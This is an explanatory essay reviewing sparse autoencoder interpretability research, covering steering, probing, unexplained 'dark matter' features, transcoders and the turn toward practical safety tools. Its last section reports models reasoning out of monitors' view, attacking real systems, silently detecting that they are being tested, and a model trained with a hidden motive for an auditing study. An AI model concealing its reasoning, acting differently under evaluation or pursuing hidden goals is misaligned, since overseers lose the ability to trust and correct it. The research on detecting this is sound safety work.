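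Wu and colleagues also found that, for every method, stronger steering made the replies follow the instruction less well. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar problem in a safety application. Turning up latents connected with refusal made a model harder to trick into answering dangerous requests, but lowered its scores on standard benchmarks, even for harmless inputs.

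### Choosing a better latent

Arad and colleagues replied that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong latents. People usually choose a latent by the text that activates it, which is a poor guide to how the latent affects the output.

They first multiply a latent's direction by the table the model uses to score its vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens the direction most favours. The latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are among those 20. To find its output score, they turn the latent up while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked of the 20 becomes.

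They scored 100 random latents from each layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Few latents scored high on both measures. In the first half of the layers, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third, most had high output scores and input scores near zero. A layer 8 latent that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up did nothing at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Turning it up made the model write about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

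In their own steering test, latents with high output scores produced two to three times as many of the expected words. That test is somewhat circular because it counts the same 20 tokens used to define the output score. Their rerun of AxBench on the 9-billion-parameter model is a more independent test.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
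| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the filter, SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came fairly close at layer 20. The filter accounts for most of the gain at layer 20, but at layer 31 it added only 0.083 to the SAE score. The rerun had already raised the layer 31 score by 0.247 with the full set of latents, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled different instructions, or that the language model doing the scoring is inconsistent.

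The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the test. In the earlier experiments, even a much looser cutoff of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The filter is useful for finding any latent that steers well, but someone who needs a particular concept may learn only that its latent won't work.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got SAEs close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using labelled data both to select latents and to rename them. I find this a convincing defence of the latents, since the SAEs contained better directions than the original labels suggested, but less so of the method, whose main attraction was that it needed no labelled data. LoRA is also a modest target, since it scores well below prompting.

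Researchers have not settled how to choose which latents to use for steering. A common method is to rank latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour and use the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this method and found that it did not pick the best latents for steering. Latents whose directions resembled that of a linear probe steered about equally well, which suggests that an SAE may divide one useful direction among several latents.

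### Latents as detectors

A company could use latents to detect dangerous requests without steering the model. The standard alternative is a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text and the other on the SAE latents computed from those activations. The team included Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who had helped build Gemma Scope.

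An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to capture. Researchers hoped the latents would still present the information more conveniently. If one latent means "basketball", a classifier should need only a few examples to find it and should be hard to mislead with wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested small training sets, wrong labels and sets in which one answer was much rarer than the other. On average, the SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations in each of these conditions.

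*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that encouraging results kept disappearing once the researchers, who "really wanted SAEs to win", looked for a stronger method to compare against.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results after comparing SAE-based probes with linear probes for detecting harmful intent. The team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority, less than a year after Google released Gemma Scope and a few months after Welch's video.

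Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that such evaluations mostly use good labels and test data similar to the training data. Its objection appears in a report on using SAE probes to find personal information for Rakuten, so it has a commercial interest in SAE probes working well. Kantamneni and colleagues already addressed part of the objection by testing with wrong labels and scarce data. The concern about test data is fairer, because a deployed detector will certainly encounter data unlike its training set.

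### Finding concepts nobody named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept the negative results but think these results come from the wrong kind of task. AxBench and the probing study both start with a concept already chosen, and once a person can name a concept, they can write a prompt or collect examples of it. SAEs should be more useful when researchers are looking for concepts they don't yet know.

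One of their examples is about what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

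Another example is closer to the video's subject. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, a latent for "rabbit" was already active, along with one for words that rhyme with "it". The second line duly ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had settled on the rhyme in advance, and further interventions supported that. (The method was a close relative of the SAE.)

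Peng and colleagues also point out that mistakes matter less in this kind of work. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector of protests, but it can still give a researcher the idea that protests matter. The researcher can then check this by labeling the headlines directly, without using the SAE again.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs as detectors. The headline study, which Movva led, is evidence about headlines rather than about how a language model works. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried SAEs on two tasks that closely resemble discovery: finding misleading correlations in data and spotting badly labelled datasets. The SAEs seemed promising at both until simpler methods gave similar results. The couplet supports Peng and colleagues better, because researchers would have had to think of looking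 for "rabbit" before they could train a linear probe for it.

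## Measurements: how much the method leaves unexplained

Researchers who use an SAE to look for new concepts can find only those for which it has a latent. In a short note, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", Chris Olah tried to estimate how many concepts an SAE misses. The note appeared in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early ideas that the company's researchers compare to remarks at a lab meeting.

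Anthropic trained an SAE that found 13 million features in Claude, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If Claude has a feature for each, it has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rare in the training text.

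A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion. Amodei similarly guesses in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model has a billion or more concepts.

The same reasoning applies to people. Claude could identify Chris Olah, although Anthropic was a long way from extracting a feature for him. A model may also have many features for particular passages it has memorised, each of them hardly ever active. Olah thought rare features might be the vast majority, though each would matter less than a common one.

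### Why rare features are hard to extract

Olah compares the method to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars and, as it improves, fainter ones. The training loss explains this pattern. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, and a latent for it would reduce the loss by g on each of them. Adding the latent lowers the average loss by about p × g, so if two features have the same g and one is a hundred times rarer, a latent for the rarer one lowers it by only a hundredth as much. Training therefore tends to fill a limited number of latents with common features. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that, for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE had learned it.

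Rare features also give an SAE very few examples to learn from. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared at most 16 times in the training data of any Gemma Scope SAE. Olah suspected that without a major breakthrough, features below some frequency would be effectively impossible to extract. He left open whether someone could make the method efficient enough to reach them.

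### Does every fact need its own feature?

Claude knows about many things for which the SAE had no latent, so the gap Olah noticed is real. The factor of a hundred is much less certain. A feature for San Francisco could divide into many finer ones for its shops and streets, but a feature for Arabic script or for a misspelled variable doesn't obviously divide into a hundred.

The estimate also assumes that each known fact has its own feature, and street intersections are a good reason to doubt this. A city with 1,000 streets has 499,500 possible pairs, but a model could represent any pair by activating two of 1,000 street features. It would still have to store which streets cross, but it could do that in its weights, without a separate feature for each intersection. It might likewise represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, a street and part of a name.

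Shone and Dunlap found that language models implement facts in a distributed way, in companion research cited in their paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and disputes the evidence for superposition. Cammarata worked with Olah on "Zoom In", the 2020 article that introduced the idea, and now thinks they misread their main example. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (The count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.) On this view, a network short of neurons gives them broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated concepts together. Some features that SAEs seem to miss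 may then not exist as separate features. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Olah presented his idea as a possibility and put a question mark in the title. Welch's title has no question mark, and he makes the comparison too early in the video for viewers to judge how much the estimate depends on assumptions.

### The error that researchers can measure

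Other researchers use "dark matter" for the reconstruction error e, which they can measure directly.

This error says little about the number of missing features. Suppose that an SAE lacks N features, that each is present on a fraction p of tokens, and that each accounts for a share s of the variance when present. If they don't overlap much, together they leave roughly

$$N \times p \times s$$

of the variance unexplained. The normally trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on Gemma left 15% unexplained. If s is one tenth, 150,000 missing features that each occur once in 100,000 tokens would account for that, but so would 1.5 billion that each occur once in a billion.

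Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at the structure of the error instead. They ran existing SAEs on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B so that Bx came as close as possible to e, then tested it on held-out activations. Bx predicted about half of the variance in e (15 to 72% across SAEs), whereas it would have predicted none if the error were random noise. A weighted sum of the entries of x also predicted the size of the error on each token. The paper's summary gives over 90% for this second prediction, and the individual results range from 70 to 95%.

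Missing features would produce an error that is partly predictable in this way. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength aᵢ, and the directions are nearly at right angles, then the dot product of dᵢ and x is close to aᵢ. A matrix can therefore pick out the missing features and add them up:

$$Bx = \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} (d_i \cdot x)\,d_i \;\approx\; \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} a_i d_i = e$$

The rest of the error, e − Bx, is harder to explain. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less predictable error, but e − Bx stayed about the same size. In other layers e − Bx shrank somewhat, although Engels and colleagues had fewer SAEs to compare there.

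If the rest of the error also consisted of features that lacked a latent, a new SAE should have been able to learn them. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part of the error. The one for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained. The one for the rest left 59%, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they agree with a further test, in which the size of the remaining error was harder to predict from x. The remaining error also worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise.

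There is fairly strong evidence that building larger SAEs is not enough, at least for the middle layers. Larger SAEs find more features, but they mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant gives a good estimate of a larger SAE's error on the same token. The encoder is not the main problem either. When Engels and colleagues kept the decoder's directions and used a slower, more careful method to choose the active latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the unpredictable part barely changed. They had a little more success predicting it from the SAEs of earlier parts of the model. They conclude there is room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

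Explained variance can also make an SAE look better than it is. A tougher test is to replace the model's real activations with the SAE's output. In the forum thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimates that doing this at a single layer usually leaves the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda thought this seemed true but warned that converting the result into computing power is difficult.

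Nanda's account of the clock-arithmetic network passes this kind of test, since the network did slightly better without the parts the account left out. But a full-size language model does worse without what an SAE leaves out.

### Features spread across layers

An SAE trained at a single point in the model can also miss features that are spread across layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so three layers could each add a third of the same feature. An SAE trained on one layer's output would capture only a fragment, and separate SAEs on all three might represent the fragments as different features. Researchers call this cross-layer superposition. Conversely, SAEs on successive layers may duplicate each other by learning the same feature.

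*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes several kinds of model trained to deal with this. One is the crosscoder, an SAE for the activations of several layers joined into one long list. In this paper's version, each latent takes its input from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and any later one, so a single latent can represent a feature that several layers share.

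A transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input x of a perceptron block and learns to predict the block's output from a small number of active latents, by reducing

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert^2$$

SAEs can show which latents are active before and after a block, but not how the block computed the second set from the first. With transcoders, the direct connection between two latents is linear if the attention patterns are held fixed. Researchers can then calculate how much one latent contributed to another and trace an answer back through the model.

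A perceptron block's computation is partly linear. A skip transcoder handles the linear part with an extra term, W_skip x, so its latents can model the rest. A cross-layer transcoder extends the method to all the perceptron blocks at once.

The main drawback is size. If latents in each layer of a 26-layer model can write to that layer and every later one, there are 351 pairs of layers to connect instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues trained single-layer SAEs and transcoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest. Their crosscoders cover four layers of each model.

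Skip connections improved reconstruction in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. On a test prompt, the cross-layer version also needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the influence on the model's output. This makes an answer easier to trace, but the trace can still leave out part of the computation. Unexplained variance can be misleading on its own. Ordinary SAEs for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as those for the attention and perceptron blocks, but putting their output back into the model harmed its predictions more.

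McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. The open problems they list include how much SAEs miss, how much this matters in practice, and whether anyone can find the "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features, which is another use of the phrase.

### From full explanations to useful readings

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hoped that this research would lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

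Real MRI scans can mislead as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in emotional situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places it tested. Méloux and colleagues see the readable latents of random networks as the same kind of false positive. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, give its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives. A scan for dishonesty would need that, since a false alarm and a missed problem could both do harm.

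The two best-known industry teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team had already given SAEs a lower priority, and in December 2025 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now puts more effort into work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable.

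The safety problems have also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its written reasoning may miss more. Models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into text. Researchers train one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words, and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the pair for accurate reconstruction. Like an SAE, the pair is an autoencoder, but it encodes the activations as a passage of text instead of a few active latents. Because the text isn't limited to a fixed set of latents, it could in principle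 mention a coffee shop that comes up too rarely for an SAE to learn a latent for it.

But a description can be inaccurate even if the second copy can rebuild the activations from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable explanations. They still found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. In one example, the explanation showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", much as the earlier work with latents had suggested.

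Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude had detected that it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed such signs 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned the possibility in its own text. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark but below 1% in ordinary conversations, which makes it unlikely that the method produces these signs at random. However, the copy that writes the explanations is also a language model, and it might detect that a scenario looks artificial even if the original model had not.

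An auditing experiment is a firmer test, because the researchers knew the answer. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors with natural language autoencoders found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data used to train it in. Auditors without the autoencoders found it in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

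The explanations sometimes include false details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Researchers can check such details against the original text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every list of activations it describes. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) recently improved in *Circuits Updates*, needs only one matrix per layer to read out concepts.

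Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that turn activations into text, although Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With 2027 only weeks away, finding a planted motive in about one attempt in seven is still far from reliably detecting most problems.
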